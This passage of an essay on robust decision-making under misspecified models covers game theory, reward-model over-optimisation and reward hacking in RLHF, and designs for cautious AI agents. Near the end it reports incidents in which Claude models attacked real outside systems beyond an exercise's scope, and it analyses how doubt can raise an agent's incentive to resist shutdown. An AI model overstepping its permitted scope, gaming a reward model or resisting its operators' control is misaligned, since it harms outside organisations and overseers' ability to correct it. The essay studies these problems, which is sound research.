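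A third party can exploit the same mechanism when players do not doubt their models. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies naive players who see only a noisy signal of their neighbours' combined influence and fit a simple model to it. A designer who distorts the signal can steer their behaviour without changing their incentives. The two firms are a special case. Suppose each sees only a signal of its rival's output, and the designer adds 0.1 to it. Each firm then learns to expect 0.4, sees 0.4 on average and produces 0.3. Both produce what they would if they feared an extra 0.1 of rival output, though neither doubts its model. A concern about misspecification that depends on how well the model fits would not protect them, because their models fit perfectly.

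Zhu and Han prove that such learning converges if, among other conditions, each player's actions respond weakly enough to the others'. The measure of this response must be below 1, and it is ½ for the two firms. Zhu and Han also prove that a designer who adjusts the distortion slowly while the players learn quickly reaches the best distortion.

### Robust Markov games

A Markov game is a Markov decision process with several players, whose joint actions determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. In the robust version, each player judges a policy by its worst case over the transition probabilities she considers possible. The policies form a robust equilibrium if no player can raise her worst-case value by changing her policy alone. Because each player considers her worst case separately, two players may prepare for worst cases that could not both happen.

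Small doubts matter more in such games because they apply in every period. Suppose two robots run a machine together. Each earns 1 a period while the machine works, and a working machine has a 0.95 probability of still working in the next period. If it breaks, they earn nothing from then on. Either robot can leave permanently for a job that pays ½ a period. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying together is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9 to each, and leaving is worth 5.

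If the adversary can lower the machine's chance of surviving each period by 0.1, staying is worth only about 4.3 and both robots leave. A budget of just over 0.06 is enough to end cooperation. In Formenti's single-round game, (H, L) also gave each player twice the payoff of player 1's safe option, yet it survived any budget below 0.5. The calculation is the same if the robots trust the machine but each fears that its partner will leave.

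Robustness need not make equilibria harder to compute. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that, for games with a finite number of actions, finding a strategically robust equilibrium is in the complexity class PPAD. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in this class, even with two players, and nobody knows a fast general method. In two-player games, existing algorithms for Nash equilibria can also find robust ones. According to Lanzetti and colleagues, Mazumdar and colleagues showed in 2025 that a certain type of equilibrium in Markov games even becomes tractable if the players are sufficiently averse to risk and respond to payoffs imperfectly enough.

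Transition probabilities are also hard to learn. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every state, and an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each joint action needs data on all of them. The other agents are learning while it collects this data, so if it treats them as part of the environment, it will find that their behaviour has changed since its early observations. Its uncertainty set must therefore allow for both what it has not yet seen and what the other agents may learn.

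## Hedging against a wrong reward model

The robust agents described so far have a known objective but are uncertain how the world, or another player, will respond. Developers of language models often have the opposite problem, which is uncertainty about the objective. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers estimate one from human judgements, and the estimate may be wrong.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of preferring answer a to answer b is

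1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)])).

Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. It is a policy in the sense used earlier, since it gives a probability to every possible answer. The reward model is reliable only for answers like those the annotators compared, and training moves the policy towards other answers, especially ones that score too highly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early case at OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team trained a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties happened to score very well, and the trained model steered every text towards a wedding party.

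### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. For the optimisation, they used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

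With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let π₀ be the reference policy, meaning the language model before this training, let π be the policy afterwards, and let d be the square root of R(π||π₀). For best-of-n the gold score followed

d × (a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. It peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

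### The relative-entropy penalty

The usual safeguard is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference. The developer maximises

E_π[r] − βR(π||π₀),

where β is the price of relative entropy (and no longer a discount factor). The algebra behind the multiplier formula also solves this problem. With −r in place of u and β in place of λ, it gives

E_π[r] − βR(π||π₀) = β log Z − βR(π||π*), where π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z and Z = E_π₀[exp(r/β)].

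The last term is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

In the multiplier formula, an adversary chooses the distribution and tilts it towards low utility, whereas here the developer chooses it and tilts it towards high scores. A low λ therefore reflects distrust of the model, while a low β reflects trust in the reward model.

Suppose a flawed answer has probability 0.01 under the reference policy, and the reward model scores it 10 and every other answer 0. With β = 1, the flawed answer's weight is 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220, against 0.99 for all the others combined, so its probability rises to 99.6 per cent. With β = 2 its probability is 60 per cent, and with β = 5 it is 7 per cent. But if the score of 10 were correct, β = 5 would also limit an excellent answer to 7 per cent, and the policy's average reward would be 0.7 out of a possible 10.

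### Which reward errors the penalty covers

Although the tilt goes towards high scores, the penalty does give some protection. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising the penalised score is the same as maximising the worst-case reward over a limited set of errors. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the reward model overrates answer a. The adversary may choose any errors that satisfy

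E_π₀[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

For every such error, the policy's true average reward is at least E_π[r] − βR(π||π₀). The adversary's best choice is Δ(a) = β log[π(a)/π₀(a)]. The more the policy has raised an answer's probability relative to π₀, the more this error overrates that answer.

In the example with β = 1, the optimal policy guards against the possibility that the flawed answer is overrated by 4.6 and all the others are underrated by 5.4. Every answer would then be worth 5.4, so the policy could not gain by changing its mix of answers. With β = 5, it guards against overrating of 9.7 and underrating of 0.3. A larger penalty on relative entropy therefore protects against greater overrating. In 2021, Eysenbach and Levine studied a related method that rewards a policy for being random instead of for staying close to a reference. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Eysenbach and Levine's plots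 suggested that stronger regularisation might make a policy less robust, but the opposite holds when distance is measured from a reference policy.

The set of errors is narrower than it may seem, because the adversary can overrate one answer only if it underrates others. If the flawed answer is really worth 0 and the other scores are correct, the error lies outside the set at every β. For an error outside the set, the guarantee falls by

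β log E_π₀[exp(Δ/β)].

If the flawed answer is worth −10, for instance, this deduction is about 2.1 with β = 5, and the guarantee drops from 0.31 to −1.8. The policy actually earns −0.7, whereas the reference policy earns −0.1. The penalty limited the damage, but it would have been better not to train on this reward model.

Experiments by Gao and colleagues also suggest that the penalty's benefits are modest. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

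### Rare answers with extreme scores

The penalty guarantees nothing if the overrating Δ is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. E_π₀[exp(Δ/β)] is then infinite for every β, and so is the deduction from the guarantee. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score while their relative entropy from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero, so they incur almost no penalty.

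For example, suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t² for any t above 1. One answer in a million then scores above 1,000, and such answers average 2,000. A policy that raises their combined probability to 1 per cent raises the average score by about 20 points, at a relative entropy of 0.08. Raising the probability of answers that score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds about 20 points, but at a relative entropy of only 0.00015. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 20 points would require a relative entropy of at least 200. If the extreme scores are all errors, then however high the average score rises, users see almost the same answers as before and gain nothing.

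If the error has thin tails and is independent of true quality, the penalty works much better. The score r is quality plus error, so exp(r/β) is a quality factor times an error factor. Because the two are independent, the policy favours high quality exactly as it would without the error, and lowering β raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper bound. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, which independent, thin-tailed error can't explain. Kwa and colleagues conclude that errors and quality are probably linked, so that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad.

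They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with very high scores found only slightly better ones, and these were so improbable that using the best one 1 per cent of the time would add 13 units of relative entropy and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Both models are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. A developer can rule out the problem by capping the scores, but a cap can introduce its own error. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

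### Several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model design with open models and made a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and combined the scores in three ways:

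- the average of the five
- the lowest of the five
- the average minus a multiple of the variance across the five

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers and noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 75 per cent over a single reward model. The score still fell eventually when the ensemble's rewards were simply averaged, but not under the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small relative-entropy penalty of 0.01 to prevent the fall. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which worsened its results.

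An ensemble of reward models is a set Q of structured models. Taking the lowest score is a form of maxmin, and subtracting the variance from the mean score resembles smooth ambiguity aversion. Coste and colleagues take the lowest score separately for each answer, which, like rectangularity, is more cautious than ordinary maxmin. An ensemble therefore deals with ambiguity. If all its members make the same error, Q is misspecified because the truth lies outside it, and no way of combining their scores will reveal the error.

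Suppose each of five reward models has a 20 per cent chance of overrating a certain flawed answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is about one in 3,000. If the errors have a common cause, the chance is still 20 per cent, and taking the lowest of the five scores does not help.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found both kinds of error in practice. They pretrained five T5 language models with different seeds and made five reward models from each, for three tasks and at three sizes. The 25 reward models for a task had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. This disagreement made ensembles from different pretraining runs more useful than ensembles from a single run. In a summarisation task, best-of-n answers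 beat those of the reference policy 90 per cent of the time with an ensemble from different runs, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble from a single run, and 85.3 per cent with a single reward model.

Some errors persisted even in the more diverse ensembles. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can move a policy so far from the data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

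Adding members has limited value for the same reason. If each member's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of k members has an error variance of

s² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

With a correlation of one half, five members reduce the variance by 40 per cent, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 50 per cent. Disagreement among members is also an unreliable guide to where more data would help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that Gleave and Irving used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to collect, and did no better than choosing at random.

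### A chi-squared penalty

Another option is to keep a single reward model but measure the distance from the reference policy differently. Under relative entropy, the probability of an answer can grow by a factor that is exponential in its score divided by β. With half the χ² divergence as the penalty, the best policy is

π(a) = π₀(a) × (1 + [r(a) − E_π₀[r]]/β),

as long as β is high enough that no probability becomes negative. The growth is now only linear in the score. The flawed answer with a score of 10 would end up with 11 per cent of the probability at β = 1, instead of 99.6 per cent.

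This formula also shows when training helps. The policy's gain in true reward equals the covariance between score and true reward under the reference policy, divided by β. Any reward model that is positively correlated with the truth on the reference policy's own answers therefore leads to an improvement. Relative entropy offers no such assurance, as a slightly richer example shows. Both penalties use β = 2:

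| Kind of answer | Score | True reward | Share under the reference | Share with relative entropy | Share with χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 50% | 15% | 23% |
| Good | 2 | 2 | 49% | 40% | 72% |
| Flawed | 10 | −5 | 1% | 45% | 5% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.93 | −1.43 | 1.16 |

The correlation between score and true reward is about 0.29. The two penalties can differ in strength at the same β, but tuning β does not close the gap between them. The gain over the reference is at most about 0.02 with the relative-entropy penalty but can reach 0.42 with the χ² penalty.

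*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using this correlation. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy earns. For tasks with many steps, the paper applies the χ² penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions, because changing a few actions can put a car, for example, in quite different traffic. It also proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In tests that included traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language models, penalising the situations reached gave better true rewards than penalising actions alone. The χ² version was also usually less sensitive to the choice of β than the relative entropy version. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated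 Proxies* (2026) extends this work by training a policy for the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, derive the χ² penalty from the theory of pessimism in offline learning. They add it to a method that trains directly on comparisons by changing one line of the algorithm. The resulting policy provably does almost as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. However, the proof assumes that the policies under consideration include the optimal one for the true reward, which amounts to assuming that Q contains the true reward. The proof therefore covers errors due to scarce data but not misspecification.

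The correlation condition is more useful against misspecification, since a developer can check it by having people judge a sample of the reference policy's answers. But a small sample may miss rare, disastrous answers. A sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no copy of the flawed answer in the table. If that answer were worth less than about −10, the correlation would be negative and the χ² penalty would also make the policy worse than the reference.

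### More comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can safely move from the reference if its reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their theoretical model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a policy may move a relative entropy of at most K. Its gain in true reward can't exceed

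σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The safe distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 to it, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by about 10 per cent if p is 1.

They tested this on more recent models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 test prompts they drew 8,192 answers, then either picked the one with the highest proxy score or reweighted them all by exp(r/β), the formula for π*. With up to 300,000 error-free comparisons, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence that it follows the square root.

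In this experiment, the gold model both supplies the labels and scores the results, so more data can only bring the proxy closer to the standard used to evaluate it. Human annotators, however, may share a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, and more of their comparisons would then make the reward model reproduce that bias more precisely. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the trained policy's answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before. New comparisons can expose errors the reward model made by extrapolating, but if the annotators also prefer a flawed answer, its score will stay high after retraining.

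## Cautious AI agents that doubt their world models

Besides its reward model, an AI agent relies on assumptions about the systems it acts on, the people it deals with and what it is allowed to do, and any of these can be wrong. Several researchers have designed agents that act as if their whole world model might be false, and have proved that some of these agents avoid certain kinds of harm. Such proofs are most useful if they hold even when all of the agent's hypotheses are false, but many assume that one hypothesis is true.

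This assumption is hard to meet when an agent shares the world with others like it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each try to learn to play well against every strategy on a list. The strategy that achieves this may not be on the list, in which case at least one player faces an opponent that the list leaves out.

### Deferring to a mentor

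Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that uses Bayes' rule to update its weights on a list of world models. At each step, the agent builds a set of models, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then applies maxmin to this set, which changes with the data, by following the plan whose worst case across the models is best.

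A mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program, can act in the agent's place. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value of the mentor's behaviour under those models. The agent asks the mentor to act when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its own worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks falls to zero.

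Their safety theorem covers events that nobody has listed as dangerous. Let E be an event that has never happened. The agent's list is rich enough to contain a copy of the true world model that agrees with it until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. No past data can separate the two, so the copy keeps a constant share, c, of the true model's weight. As long as the agent keeps the copy in its set, any plan that causes E is worth zero in the worst case, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

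(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true model. If c is 0.1 and w is 0.01, keeping this risk below 1 per cent takes a β of 0.99999.

If w is zero, the bound disappears. Cohen and Hutter reply that the list can include every world model that a computer could simulate, which makes the assumption mild but the calculation intractable. With a short list, the assumption matters much more. Suppose the agent plays the coin game with two models, which put the chance of heads at 0.4 and 0.9, and the true chance is 0.6. After a hundred typical tosses, only the 0.4 model is left in the agent's set, even with a β of 0.99999, and the agent bets on tails. A mentor who bets on heads would earn an average of 0.2 a round. But under the 0.4 model, betting on heads loses on average, so the agent sees no reason to ask the mentor.

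### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, put the caution in a separate guardrail that can veto an agent's actions. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, so the committee avoids underestimating the danger by acting on the most serious warning from any member.

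The guardrail ranks theories by their current weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm given by any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the estimate has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below the true probability of harm. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million and δ is 1 per cent, α must be below one in a hundred million, so the guardrail must keep even theories that the data have almost ruled out.

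Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that chooses among ten options. The game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. Explosions were frequent when α was close to one. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simple average over the theories. The experiment does not test misspecification, because the true theory was always among those considered.

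They remark that the weights still converge to the best-fitting theories when the true theory is missing, as in Berk's theorem. However, the bound on harm can still fail. In the coin game, if the agent has bet on tails and heads counts as harm, the closest theory gives a 0.4 probability of harm when the true probability is 0.6. A guardrail that allows risks of up to 0.5 would therefore allow the bet.

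### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Quantilizers need no list of world models. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the idea, which Jessica Taylor proposed. Her motivating example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a careful trader might take. It ranks them by the stated objective and picks at random from the best fraction q.

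No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected amount of any harm rises by at most the same factor. If careful traders have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, a quantilizer with a q of 1 per cent has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. The designer does not need to know what the harm is, but the base behaviour does need to be safe in the world where the agent acts.

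The bound weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and each has a probability of 10 per cent under the base distribution. The whole sequence has a probability of one in ten billion under that distribution. But if each of these actions scores highest on the objective, a quantilizer with a q of 10 per cent takes all ten with certainty. Quantilizing over whole plans restores the bound, but this requires a trusted base distribution over plans.

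### Treating the stated goal as evidence

The agent in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) doubts its objective. It treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets that function in the context of the environment the designer wrote it for.

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot only on roads and grass, and the stated reward happens to give water a value of zero. The robot considers many possible true rewards and favours those under which its behaviour in the test setting would have scored well. Since it never met water there, values of 10, 0 and −10 for water all explain the stated reward equally well. A risk-averse robot that later comes to a pond therefore goes round it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, including using the worst reward for each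 state and using the worst for a whole route. Taking the worst separately for each state is more cautious, for the same reason that rectangular sets are.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the approach helped reduce the side effects of badly specified rewards in their experiments. It can help only with differences the robot can represent. If the robot's sensors record ponds and roads as the same surface, every candidate reward gives them the same value, so the true reward, which distinguishes them, is not among the candidates.

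### Hypotheses that leave something open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which changes what counts as a hypothesis. In Appel and Kosoy (2025), *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a hypothesis gives a convex set of probability distributions for each action instead of a single distribution. A household robot might have precise probabilities for how objects move but only ranges of probabilities for what people do. A hypothesis is true if the actual distribution always lies in the set, even if that distribution changes in response to the agent. Regret is the shortfall from the best worst-case value that an agent could secure if it knew the true hypothesis.

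In the coin game, the agent might consider two hypotheses about the chance of heads, "between 0.3 and 0.45" and "between 0.55 and 0.7". If the true chance is 0.6, the second hypothesis is true. Under that hypothesis, betting on heads earns at least 0.1 a round on average, so an agent with low regret eventually averages at least about that much. A fair coin would satisfy neither hypothesis, but the agent can add a third, "anything may happen", which is always true. Its worst-case value is 0, because the agent can choose not to bet. Low regret against this hypothesis amounts to Lanzani's safety property, and low regret against precise hypotheses is close to his consistency property. The guarantee still assumes that some hypothesis is true. A vague hypothesis is enough, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

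Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a proof-of-concept agent of this kind for simple problems without changing states. It had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learners in a small test. Its update rule also avoids the change of plan in Ellsberg's urn. When the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it still counts, for each possible urn, what its bet would have won on yellow:

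- If the urn has no yellow balls, "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 from black and nothing from yellow.
- If the urn has no black balls, the same bet is worth nothing from black and 2/3 from yellow.

The bet is therefore still worth 2/3 at worst, compared with 1/3 for "red or yellow", so the agent keeps it. Unlike an agent with a rectangular set, it does not have to ignore that 30 balls are red.

Appel and Kosoy proved that regret grows like √T over T rounds for two classes of problem, but their algorithm is too slow to use. Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a special case in which rewards are linear and the actions and outcomes each fill a ball. The learner keeps a set of average outcomes it has reason to think possible and chooses the action with the best worst case in that set. If the results fall outside the set, the learner enlarges it. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a regret bound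 of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved to √T. Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, make the problem NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

This learner assumes the worst that a hypothesis allows but is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, and it learns what harm the environment can do by experiencing it. Over a million rounds, a regret of √T equals about a thousand rounds' worth of loss. That is acceptable if every round starts afresh, but not if one bad round can do irreversible harm. Cohen and Hutter note that no general regret bound is possible in environments with such traps, so their performance results cover what their agent eventually achieves but not how soon.

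### Models that did not doubt a premise

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

The model Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the systems it reached as part of a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the exercise on its own, and they judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the exercise itself, the model clearly drew that conclusion in its written reasoning about 1 per cent of the time. It could recognise the evidence but did not use it to question its starting premise.

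Anthropic then reran the exercise from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning allowed for the systems being real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then, in 22 per cent of runs, the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

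A misspecification-averse agent would have considered how its plan would turn out if its target were real rather than simulated. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability of a real target at 5 per cent. Suppose the action is worth 1 if the target is simulated and −10 if it is real, and stopping is worth 0. Going ahead then has an expected utility of 0.45, so an expected-utility maximiser would proceed. An agent with multiplier preferences would stop once its aversion parameter κ exceeded about 0.11. At that value, the probability of a real target under its worst-case model is about 15 per cent.

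When the questioner asked why it was continuing, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate to 1–2 per cent or less. At 1 per cent, the robust agent stops only if κ exceeds about 0.34. At zero it never stops, because the adversary cannot use an outcome that the model rules out. An agent that can argue its own estimate down can therefore remove its protection.

Lanzani's rule, which makes an agent more concerned about misspecification when its models fit badly, might not have helped either. Mythos 5 interpreted realistic details as signs of a very elaborate simulation. A perfect simulation would look exactly like the real internet, so no observation from inside the exercise could count against being in one. The agent would have had to decide based on what was at stake, or ask someone outside.

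Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise authorised the attack, so doubting whether the system was real would not have addressed its error. In reruns, further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

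Anthropic also tested other models in simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were less reckless than Mythos 5 under the same conditions, but the tests do not establish how they would respond, in a real system, to signs that it was real.

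### Objections to caution as a design rule

An agent with enough doubt about its world model will see every action as dangerous. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues came close to this at low values of α, and they list limiting overcaution as an open problem. A little doubt usually causes only a small loss when actions can vary smoothly, as the firm's choice of output showed, but a veto either blocks an action or allows it. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids paralysis by handing over to the mentor when every plan has a worst-case value of zero, but an agent with nobody to take over would have no acceptable action left.

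A cautious agent also needs a safe action to fall back on. Stopping is safe in a security exercise, but not for a car in fast traffic. Even where stopping is safe, the agent must be able to do it. A third Claude model attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic reran that exercise with an added instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model did so in every run within four turns of finding the target gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up when it could no longer reach its target, but the command did not work. The model tried seven more times during the exercise, in which it also broke into another organisation's system. In these cases, a working way to end the task might have helped more than a better theory of how agents should doubt their models.

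Someone must also choose the reference model and the level of caution, whether expressed as β, α, q or κ. The proofs don't settle these choices, because the bounds in Cohen and Hutter and in Bengio and colleagues depend on the prior weight of the true model, which nobody knows. The agent seems a poor judge in the middle of a task. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. It would be safer to fix the premises and the level of caution in advance, and to have a separate system assess the evidence without reading the agent's arguments. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not.

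The agent's worst case may include human intervention, which is more troubling. Suppose the numbers are the same as in the simulation example, but −10 is the agent's utility from being shut down by its operators, which it expects with 5 per cent probability. An agent that trusts its model would give up 0.55 to rule out a shutdown. An agent that doubts its model would give up 1 at the κ where the robust value of carrying on is zero, so fear of misspecification nearly doubles its incentive to resist control.

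Cohen and Hutter give a partial reason to expect that an agent won't disable its off switch. They prove that, with high probability, an unprecedented event cannot help their agent achieve a better worst-case value, so if nobody has ever disabled the switch, the agent has nothing to gain by doing so. This result covers only the first time the switch is disabled, and it requires the true world model to be among those the agent considers. Inverse reward design suggests treating a shutdown as further evidence of what the designer wants. An agent that is unsure of its goal then has a reason to accept the correction, though it would have less reason if it had become certain of a wrong goal.

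Finally, a cautious agent may never try the action that would reveal its error, like the monopolist who never tests the high price. A mentor can test it instead. If the mentor sometimes charges the high price, the agent sees the sales and can adopt that price. Cohen and Hutter show that their agent can end up doing better than its mentor. But if the mentor never charges the high price either, the agent can keep to the low price forever and still match its mentor, as the theorem guarantees.
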